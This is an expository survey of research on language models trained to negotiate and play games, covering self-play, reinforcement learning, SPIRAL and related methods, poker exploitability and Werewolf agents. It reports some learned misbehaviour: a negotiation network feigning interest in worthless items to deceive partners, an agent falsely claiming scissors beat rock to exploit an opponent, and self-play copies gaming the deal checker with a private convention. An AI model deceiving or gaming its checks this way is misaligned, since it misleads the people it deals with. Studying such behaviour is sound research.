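|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hat | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A takes one book, two hats and the ball, which leaves B with two books and one hat. A scores 6 and B scores 5. If A then swaps the book for B's hat, A scores 7 and B scores 6. No further trade can help one player without hurting the other, so this division is Pareto-optimal. To find such a swap, the players have to learn from each other's messages who wants what, and either may lie.

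When the conversation ends, each player separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both players score 0 if their entries conflict or if they give up without a deal. The program that set up the game has both value tables, so it can score any deal.

### Keeping the language readable

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a small network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

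When both sides of the conversation kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on the final division, so a private code that both copies understood could earn as much as English. The researchers therefore froze one side as the original imitation network and trained only the other. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they also made one ordinary training update on the human dialogues. For much the same reason, Cicero's designers later penalized planned moves that strayed from human play.

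The researchers also tested a simple form of search. Before each message, the network wrote 10 candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. The table gives the network's average score first and its partner's second, with failed deals counted as 0.

| Method | Against the imitation network | Against people | Deals reached with people |
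|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Search | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the network's score against its training partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The trained network often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitation network, but people tended to walk away, even though doing so earned them nothing. The version with both methods outscored the people it faced, but only by lowering their scores. Its own score of 4.6 was no better than the imitation network's 4.7.

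The network also learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to it, a tactic nobody had programmed. In one game, only the two hats earned it points, at 5 each, but it began by asking for the hats and four books. It then gave up the books and received both hats, for the maximum score of 10.

### Ten rounds of self-play with GPT-3.5

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the same game, giving it the rules but no example dialogues. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 records because each game was recorded from both players' points of view. The researchers kept the records with above-average scores, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and used the new model for the next round. This filtered fine-tuning only imitates good dialogues, whereas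 the reinforcement learning described earlier also makes bad ones less likely.

The researchers also varied how competitive the game was. If a player's items are worth X points and the partner's are worth Y, the player's reward is

R = X + λY

With λ = 0, this is the original, semi-competitive game. With λ = 1, both players receive the total, so the game is fully cooperative. With λ = −1, it is zero-sum. The two divisions from the example above then give these rewards to A and B:

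| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 6 and 5 | 11 and 11 | +1 and −1 |
| After the swap | 7 and 6 | 13 and 13 | +1 and −1 |
| No deal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The swap adds 2 points to each player's reward in the cooperative game, 1 in the semi-competitive game, and nothing under strict competition.

Scores rose sharply in the first two versions, including in 1,175 dialogues with people, whom the researchers paid more for higher scores.

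| Version | Partner | Score before and after | Deals before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | A copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive | People | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative | A copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The highest possible average in self-play is 7.5 in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one. In the cooperative game, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. Without any training on the game, GPT-4 playing against copies of itself averaged 4.3 in the semi-competitive version and 8.8 in the cooperative one.

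### Why this was not bargaining skill

GPT-3.5 started out so badly that it could improve greatly just by finishing games. It invented items, lost track of what each item was worth to it, and submitted divisions that contradicted the deal it had just made. Because its average score was 0.4, any game in which it earned even one point passed the first filter, so the first round trained it to imitate nearly every game that ended in a deal, whether or not it had bargained well.

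Liao and colleagues checked this by correlating the number of completed training rounds with the model's scores. In semi-competitive games with people, the correlation was 0.29. Among the games that ended in a deal, it was −0.04, so more training was not associated with higher scores. Dividing the average scores in the table by the share of deals gives a similar result, since the model earned roughly 6 points per completed deal with people both before and after training.

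The correlation in self-play fell only from 0.44 to 0.34, so the model got somewhat better deals from its own copies, but that improvement did not carry over to games with people. Even after ten rounds, only 49% of semi-competitive games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal division.

A small amount of human data taught the model about as much as self-play did. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 games from the 2017 dataset, it averaged 4.8 points with people before any self-play. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Self-play is more useful where no human dialogues exist, but it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored points too rarely to improve from the first round of self-play.

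The messages stayed readable, although the semi-competitive dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. By GPT-4's labels, the share of messages that contradicted the game or an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6%, whereas the 2017 network had learned to deceive. Liao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the readable messages, but tested neither. Ten rounds may have been too few for the language to drift, and a model trained on text by many people may act somewhat like a population even when it plays itself.

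Fu and colleagues (2023) had also used self-play for bargaining but left the model's weights unchanged. An AI critic commented on the negotiation, and the model tried again with earlier dialogues and feedback in its prompt. Liao and colleagues describe the resulting gains as smaller than those from repeated fine-tuning.

### The strictly competitive version

With λ = −1, the game is two-player and zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee applies, but this was the version in which self-play failed. A player can secure at least 0 by claiming every item, because either the entries conflict and the score is 0, or the player gets everything. Both players can do this, so the game is worth 0 under perfect play and there is nothing to negotiate. Positive scores were rare in training, so the researchers had to add games that ended in a valid deal worth 0.

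The model learned to reach deals with itself by entering the other player's items instead of its own. Suppose two copies of the model, A and B, agree that A gets the hats and the ball while B gets the books. A then enters the books, and B enters the hats and the ball. The entries add up to the full collection, so the program accepts them, although each player gets the wrong items. If B is instead a person who correctly enters the books, both players have claimed the books and the deal fails.

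In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without a deal. The researchers also ran 100 games against GPT-4 after each round and found no improvement, even though the model reached more and more deals with itself. The model's copies had settled on a convention that outsiders did not share, as in MacQueen and Wright's matching game. The minimax guarantee did not help, because having a model imitate the better half of its own games is not a method for finding an equilibrium.

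### Negotiators trained against fixed opponents

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models rarely have GPT-3.5's trouble completing a deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a price existed that suited both sides, the models reached a deal 86–98% of the time. They differed much more in how they divided the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The buyer's average share ranged from 12% to 62%, depending on which models were negotiating.

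Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate dialogues that DeepSeek-R1 had produced in self-play, and trained them further with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The researchers froze GPT-4.1 to keep the reward stable and to prevent two learners from settling into a degenerate pattern together. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them reach fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but lost some of the gain in surplus.

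Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a frozen seller that started as the same model. A program stopped the seller from going below its cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

R = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns the buyer 0.75, and no deal earns 0. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to many failed negotiations. It then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again while still reaching a deal about 90% of the time.

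Training raised the buyer's average reward on unseen products from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as an unfamiliar seller, the trained buyer's average fell to 0.41, and GPT-5.4's own average as a buyer fell to 0.18. The trained buyer therefore kept its lead against a harder opponent, which is better evidence of general skill than there was for the 2017 network. Liu and colleagues attribute the late gains to persuasion, though the buyer may also have learned how far it could push sellers of this kind.

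In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms as sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested each model in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for failing to reach one. With the same learning rate for every size, training raised the average score by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. A higher learning rate helped the smaller models more.

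For the two larger models at the original learning rate, the buyer lost about nine-tenths of what the seller gained. The models had mostly learned to claim more of the existing value, and had learned much less about finding trades like the book for the hat. At three times that rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, and the two sides' combined score rose.

One of the smallest models improved on average but learned a narrow strategy. Tabacof and Joglekar trained it at ten times the original learning rate, and its overall score rose by 0.050. But it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. For other models of that size, the gap was at most 0.079. The model's language also deteriorated. In 92% of its turns, pieces of the machine-readable offer leaked into the message, and more than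 half of its turns began with "I appreciate". A penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent this.

None of these three studies trained an opponent to exploit the finished negotiator. Liu and colleagues did test their buyer against hostile sellers. Its reward was 0.70 when the seller was prompted to beg, 0.50 when the seller was prompted to insult the buyer, and 0.12 when the seller was prompted to refuse nearly every offer. These sellers followed fixed instructions and did not learn from losing. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that testing against frozen opponents measures competence against a fixed set of partners, not equilibrium play.

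### A test with an adaptive adversary

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran such a test in simpler bargaining games. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide 10 coins. In each round, each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests total more than 10, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. After each round, the program reveals the hands and requests, so a player can retaliate in later rounds.

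If both players always request everything, each gets five coins. One scores 50 and the other 5, for an average of 27.5. If they give every coin to the player who values it more, the scores are 100 and 0, for an average of 50. The second arrangement is better for both over many rounds, but a partner can exploit it by taking the coins and never giving any up in return.

Ordinary self-play with reinforcement learning led to the greedy outcome, 27.5, in models from several families. The agents told each other the truth about their hands but still requested all the coins. When the researchers instead rewarded each agent with the sum of both scores, as Liao and colleagues did with λ = 1, the agents averaged 49.9 with copies of themselves. But against greedy agents they averaged only 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6.

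The researchers therefore used a method called Advantage Alignment. Reinforcement learning normally weights an action by the agent's own advantage, A¹, meaning the agent's score minus the baseline. Advantage Alignment adds a term that also uses the opponent's advantage, A²:

weight at time t = A¹_t + βγ · A²_t · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A¹_k

The sum covers the agent's earlier advantages in the game, γ gives recent ones more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The term reinforces actions that benefit the opponent if the agent has been doing well, and discourages them if it has been doing badly. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate, punish greed and then forgive. During training, they sometimes played against saved past versions of themselves.

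To test whether an agent could be exploited, Piche and colleagues froze it and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it. The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had no training on the game and used little reasoning. The new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of training produced cooperation, because greedy play no longer earned more.

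This is the best evidence here that a language agent can learn a bargaining strategy that withstands an opponent trained against it. But the opponents were 7-billion-parameter models trained to maximise their own score, so they weren't rewarded for hurting the agent unless doing so also helped them. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs also ended in greedy play, and training a model from another family with the same settings failed completely.

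The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In a version of the game with hats, books and balls but no messages, agents averaged about 111 points with the full method and 83 without the past versions, close to the greedy score of 82.5. In Trust-and-Split, removing the past versions made almost no difference. When the researchers kept the past versions but removed the added term, every run became greedy in all three games they tested.

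## SPIRAL: language models trained on two-player text games

In a two-player zero-sum text game, a language model gains nothing by cooperating with its opponent, and a program can determine the winner. Such games avoid the main difficulty of negotiation, where the agent needs its partner's agreement. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on these games, often more to improve the models' reasoning on unrelated tasks such as mathematics than to produce good players. SPIRAL used tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game.

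### SPAG: self-play on one word game

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained models on Adversarial Taboo, a game between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows the target word, and tries to lead the defender into saying it without using it first. The defender wins by announcing the word correctly and loses by announcing a wrong one. If neither wins within the turn limit, the game is a draw. The verifier is a program that searches the messages for the word.

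The models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not follow the rules reliably, so they first learned to imitate the winning players in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play. In each round, a frozen copy of the model played both sides with target words from a list of 50,000, and the researchers then trained the model on the winners' moves. Training on losing moves as well had made the process unstable and damaged the models' general language ability. The updates were offline, meaning that the model finished a whole batch of games before learning from any of them, so its opponent changed only between rounds.

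LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after three rounds of self-play. Each round also included ordinary instruction-following examples, which contributed to the gain. When Cheng and colleagues trained the imitation model on those examples without self-play, it reached 51.2, compared with 51.7 after the first self-play round. For Baichuan-2-13B, the corresponding scores were 55.8 and 56.1. Self-play on two cooperative guessing games left LLaMA-2-7B slightly below its original score.

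The models also won more often against GPT-4 after each round. However, they had imitated GPT-4, and the win rates exclude games in which a model broke the rules.

### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has one model play both sides of a game and updates it continuously as it plays, so its opponent improves along with it. The prompt specifies which player the model is. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program extracts the move, updates the game and prompts the model again as the other player.

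The three training games test different skills. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information. In Kuhn poker, each player holds one of three cards and can bluff. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which are worth different amounts to each of them. Players receive a reward only at the end of a game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. This makes Simple Negotiation zero-sum, even though a trade can benefit both players.

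A SPIRAL training run lasted 400 steps with 128 samples of play per step, or at most about 51,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. Training a 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs. SPIRAL could use so few games because the model could already understand the rules in English and reason about them.

### A separate baseline for each role

SPIRAL also subtracts a baseline from each reward. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first wins more often, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. A baseline shared by both seats cannot correct for this, because the two rewards always add up to zero. The shared average is therefore zero, and every win counts the same.

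Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running baseline b for each combination of game G and role p, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. After a game with reward R, the program calculates

b(G, p) ← 0.95 · b(G, p) + 0.05 · R

A = R − b(G, p)

The advantage A then weights the update to every token the player wrote during the game, including its reasoning. Suppose the baselines in tic-tac-toe are +0.30 for the first player and −0.30 for the second.

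| Result | Player | New baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | First | 0.285 + 0.05 = 0.335 | 1 − 0.335 = +0.665 |
| First player wins | Second | −0.285 − 0.05 = −0.335 | −1 + 0.335 = −0.665 |
| Second player wins | First | 0.285 − 0.05 = 0.235 | −1 − 0.235 = −1.235 |
| Second player wins | Second | −0.285 + 0.05 = −0.235 | 1 + 0.235 = +1.235 |

An unexpected win for the second player has nearly twice the effect of an expected win for the first.

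Without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning between 100 and 200 steps into training. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and in poker it output only a move, such as "bet". Its score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, its reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, which swung widely before shrinking to almost zero.

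*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar correction. Removing it generally hurt models trained on tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, where one seat has an advantage, but mattered much less in a cooperative game where both players receive the same score.

### Results on reasoning benchmarks

The main test used six sets of mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions and one set of questions from many subjects, none of which appeared in the game training. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

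| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

SPIRAL's advantage over imitation does not seem to be due to chance in a single training run. Over three random seeds, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 after SPIRAL and 39.6 after imitation, with a spread of about half a point each. Doubling the number of games to imitate did not improve the imitation result.

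The three large gains were all in "base" models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason at length, gained 1.4. Much of the improvement in base models may therefore come from learning to use abilities they already had, for instance by working through a problem before answering it, a habit that both games and other kinds of training can teach.

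Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, only slightly above SPIRAL's 44.5. SPIRAL followed by mathematics training reached 46.5. The reverse order reached about 48, so playing games after mathematics training added about 2 points. The gains from the two methods overlap heavily, since combining them should have helped much more if they taught quite different skills.

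Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in the model's reasoning across 290 poker games and 46,792 attempted mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model considered separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, since few mathematics problems call for this. These patterns became more common as mathematics scores rose. This is consistent with transfer from games, but any training that encouraged longer, more orderly answers could produce the same correlation.

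### Why fixed opponents worked less well

Training can make a base model's useful habits more frequent even when the rewards have little to do with good reasoning. To test whether self-play did more than this, Liu and colleagues trained the model against opponents that did not learn, instead of against a copy of itself. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base at Kuhn poker against two fixed language models and tested it on the same eight benchmarks.

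| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Its own current copy | 43.4 |

The model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores did not improve. This is good evidence that the gains from SPIRAL require more than learning the rules and the answer format. Liu and colleagues conclude that an opponent that keeps adapting stops the model from settling on a narrow way to win.

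Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern with the version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned to reason. They trained it at tic-tac-toe against a program that searches ahead with 100 simulations. On a scale from the worst observed result to perfect play, it scored 88 when moving first, compared with 75 after self-play. But at Connect Four, which neither model had practised, the model trained against the program scored 20 when moving first, while the self-play model scored 31.

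These experiments compare self-play with training against a single fixed opponent. They do not compare it with training against a varied population or a league like AlphaStar's, which also keeps the opponent from becoming predictable.

### Attempts to reproduce and extend the transfer

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code and got mixed results. On AMC-23, a set of 40 problems from a school mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 50% before training and 45% after. The original SPIRAL paper had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems, the rerun confirmed a large gain, from about 24% to 42%.

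The drop on AMC-23 is only two problems, so it is weak evidence against transfer. The rerun may also have involved much less training. Feng and colleagues say their own method takes about 30 GPU-hours and that they ran SPIRAL under an identical configuration, whereas the original run took about 200 GPU-hours on faster processors. Still, the size of SPIRAL's benefit seems to depend on how the model is trained and tested.

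Their own method, Stratagem, tries to reinforce reasoning that is useful outside the game. It replaces SPIRAL's advantage with

A_new = A_game · φ + 0.2 · ψ

GPT-4 reads the game and assigns both scores. φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the particular game, such as "King beats Queen", to 1 for general methods, such as listing cases. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning develops from turn to turn. For a winning player with a game advantage of 0.665, φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, the new advantage is 0.665 × 0.5 + 0.2, or about 0.53.

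Oddly, when a game is lost with an advantage of −0.665 and ψ = 0, the formula applies the whole penalty to fully general reasoning and none to reasoning tied to the game. Stratagem nevertheless scored 60% on AMC-23 and beat the rerun of SPIRAL on eight of nine benchmarks. But GPT-4 is now part of the verifier and rewards the kind of reasoning that mathematics requires. Because the game's rules no longer determine the whole reward, these results do not show that winning games is enough to teach that reasoning.

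MARSHAL instead changes the mix of games. Yuan and colleagues used a small version of Hanabi alongside tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. Each card played correctly earns a point for both players. MARSHAL credits each turn only with the points earned from that turn onwards, then subtracts the average for the same role. When the researchers replaced this with SPIRAL's method, which gives every turn in a game the same credit, the score on the small version of Hanabi fell from 54 to 25.

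The researchers then put the trained model into two systems where several copies work on a question together. In one, the copies argue for different answers, and in the other they cooperate. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Copies that argue | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Copies that cooperate | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

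MARSHAL improved on SPIRAL when copies of the model worked as a team, but not when the model worked alone. A version trained only on the two competitive games averaged 80.3 in the cooperative setting, which suggests that Hanabi contributed to the gain there. The largest reported gain, 10 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, is three more correct answers out of 30. The Hanabi scores come from games between copies of the same model, so they do not show whether it could cooperate with anyone else. DORA, the Diplomacy agent, developed conventions that worked only with copies of itself.

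### Did the model become a better player?

SPIRAL's benchmark scores measure reasoning, so strategic skill has to be tested separately. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base against Gemini-2.0-Flash on the three training games and three unfamiliar ones. They also tested the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B, which had no self-play training on these games.

| Game | Base model | Ordinary instruct model | After SPIRAL |
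|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

SPIRAL raised the base model's average win rate by about 41 points, but the ordinary instruct model came within 2 points of the trained model. The base model won less often than random play would at both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. In Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling a die, the base model almost never won, while the instruct model almost always did. Much of SPIRAL's improvement must therefore have come from learning to read the rules and give valid moves, as GPT-3.5's improvement did in Deal or No Deal.

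The SPIRAL model's clearest failure is in Simple Negotiation, where it won 33.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the instruct model, even though it had practised the game. A separate table of training progress gives SPIRAL 56.3% at the final step, but the percentages in that column are all consistent with just 16 games, so the lower figure is probably more reliable.

The SPIRAL model generalised better than the model trained to imitate the larger model's games. In Kuhn poker with five cards instead of three, it won 50.1% of games, compared with 28.6% for the imitation model. In Simple Negotiation with eight resources instead of five, the figures were 31.0% and 8.7%. The SPIRAL model had evidently learned more than a list of moves for the original games. But its opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, is weak by 2026 standards and was not searching for weaknesses in the model.

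The model's results against its own earlier copies are less informative. At three points in training, the current model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against the version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the opponent stays at the right level of difficulty. If the small gains accumulated, a win rate of 51.5% every 16 steps would let the final model beat the original about 82% of the time. But a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, would also win about half its games against recent copies.

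### Kuhn poker has a known solution

Kuhn poker is small enough that we can measure a player's exploitability exactly. Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king. Player 1 can check or bet one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 can bet or check, and a second check ends the hand. A player who faces a bet can fold or call, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. Harold Kuhn published the solution in 1950. In the table, α can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

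| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens | Bet with probability α | Check | Bet with probability 3α |
| Player 1 checked and now faces a bet | Fold | Call with probability α + 1/3 | Call |
| Player 2 faces a check | Bet with probability 1/3 | Check | Bet |
| Player 2 faces a bet | Fold | Call with probability 1/3 | Call |

When both follow this solution, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The bluffs have to be frequent enough to make calling worthwhile. Suppose player 1 checks a queen and player 2 bets. If α is 0, player 2 holds a king three times as often as a jack, because player 2 bets with every king but only a third of jacks. Calling then wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1 chip, the same as folding.

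To measure a language model, a tester would give it each of the 12 combinations of card and situation many times and record how often it chooses each action. With 1,000 answers per combination, the standard error of each frequency would be at most 1.6 percentage points. The tester would then calculate the opponent's most profitable reply to those frequencies for each card the opponent could hold.

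Take a cautious player 2 who bets or calls only with a king. The best response for player 1 earns the following:

- With a jack, betting makes a queen fold (+1) but loses to a king (−2), for an average of −0.5. Checking would lose 1 every time.
- With a queen, checking wins 1 from a jack. If player 2 has a king and bets, player 1 folds and loses 1, so the average is 0.
- With a king, player 1 always wins 1.

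Player 1 wins an average of (−0.5 + 0 + 1)/3, or 1/6 of a chip per hand. If both players played perfectly, player 2 would win 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the cautious player's exploitability is 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9, or about 0.22 chips per hand.

Exploitability is slightly harder to measure in SPIRAL's version of Kuhn poker, because a game includes several hands and the model may react to earlier ones. The tester would have to repeat the calculation with different histories, though this would still take far less computation than training the model. Liu and colleagues report win rates for Kuhn poker, not exploitability. Their example of good poker reasoning is a player with a jack who folds because calling cannot win. Folding is correct there, but the example does not show whether the model bluffs at the right rate.

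### Playing against an equilibrium player

Yuan and colleagues tested their models against an exact equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker and an approximate one in the larger game of Leduc poker. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also used equilibrium players. These are stricter opponents than Gemini, but, as in rock-paper-scissors, many mistakes against them don't lower a player's expected score.

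The cautious player above shows the problem, because it gains 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium player 1, exactly as much as a perfect player would. Against this opponent, it loses nothing by never bluffing with a jack or by always folding a queen to a bet. Plain errors, such as folding a king, would lose chips, but the results of these games can't distinguish the cautious player from a perfect one. A best response, however, wins 1/6 of a chip per hand from the cautious player.

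With this limitation, He and colleagues' results in Kuhn poker compare how well models avoid plain errors. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 | 70.2 |
| SPIRAL | 58.0 | 69.4 |
| MARSHAL | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Strat-Reasoner | 94.0 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.7 | 86.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92.4 | 87.8 |

SPIRAL scored well below Qwen3-4B when moving first, so self-play had not made it a strong poker player. The gap does not necessarily mean that self-play made it worse, because the original SPIRAL model started from the weaker Qwen3-4B-Base.

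Strat-Reasoner also trains two players together, but it rewards them for understanding each other. On each turn, a player writes down what it thinks the opponent intended, what move the opponent expects from it, and what the opponent will do next. A copy of the base model compares these guesses with the opponent's written reasoning and actual next move, scores each from 0 to 1, and the three scores are averaged. The method generates several answers for the same turn, and those that score above the group's average receive extra credit on top of the game's usual reward.

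In a test on the small version of Hanabi, removing this extra signal stopped the model from improving beyond the baseline. The signal depends on the opponent's private reasoning, so it is available only when the developer controls both players, as is true of the extra observations in AlphaStar's training. He and colleagues also trained agents for particular seats and found that each played best in the seat it had trained for.

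An equilibrium player has a similar drawback as a training partner. In Kuhn poker, it gives player 2 no reason to choose the correct bluffing rate, because bluffing with a jack and checking it earn the same on average. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model only against the equilibrium, it scored slightly lower at Kuhn poker than after self-play and exactly zero at all five other games, which suggests it may have stopped producing valid moves in them. A learning opponent would exploit a player that never bluffs and so push it to change. But self-play without averaging can cycle around the correct bluffing rate without settling on it.

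## Werewolf and strategies written as code: populations of language agents

SPIRAL's model learned more from a changing copy of itself than from a fixed opponent, but the experiments did not include a varied population. Other researchers have built such populations for language agents in two ways. In hidden-role games, where players conceal which side they are on, they combine language models given different styles of play with saved copies of the learning agent. In games where a short program can carry out a whole strategy, a language model writes the programs, so creating a new opponent takes a few model calls instead of a training run.

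### How Werewolf works

Werewolf is a party game in which a secret minority tries to deceive the majority. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a text version with seven players. Two are Werewolves, who know each other's roles. The other five are three ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor, who each know only their own role.

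Each night, the Werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the Werewolves chose. During the day, the survivors speak in turn and then vote to eliminate a player. The Villagers' side wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players.

A program can run Werewolf and determine the winner, so the simulator and verifier are exact. The game is zero-sum between the two sides, but the minimax guarantee does not apply because the five players on the Villagers' side must cooperate without knowing who their allies are.

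### Choosing among a language model's suggestions

A language model can identify the right strategy and still fail to play it. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. In all 100 games it concluded that it should choose at random, but its choices clearly favoured rock, so an opponent who always played paper would have won more often than they lost. In Werewolf, an agent that relied on a language model alone tended to kill player 0 on the first night, so a Doctor who noticed this could protect that player every time.

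The Werewolf agent combines an unchanged language model (GPT-3.5) with a small network trained to choose among the model's suggestions. Before each decision, the language model sorts earlier statements into likely truths and likely lies, guesses every player's role, and proposes three strategically different actions. A program converts the situation and each proposed action into lists of numbers, which the network uses to give each action a probability. The network can therefore handle free text without a fixed list of moves.

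The network first learned to imitate language-model players, then trained with reinforcement learning for 10 million steps. The population it played with began as six language-model players prompted to follow set styles, such as a quiet Werewolf, an aggressive accuser and a secretive Villager. Saved copies of the learning agent joined later. In each game, the current agent filled four seats and players from the population filled the other three, so the agent had both unfamiliar teammates and opponents.

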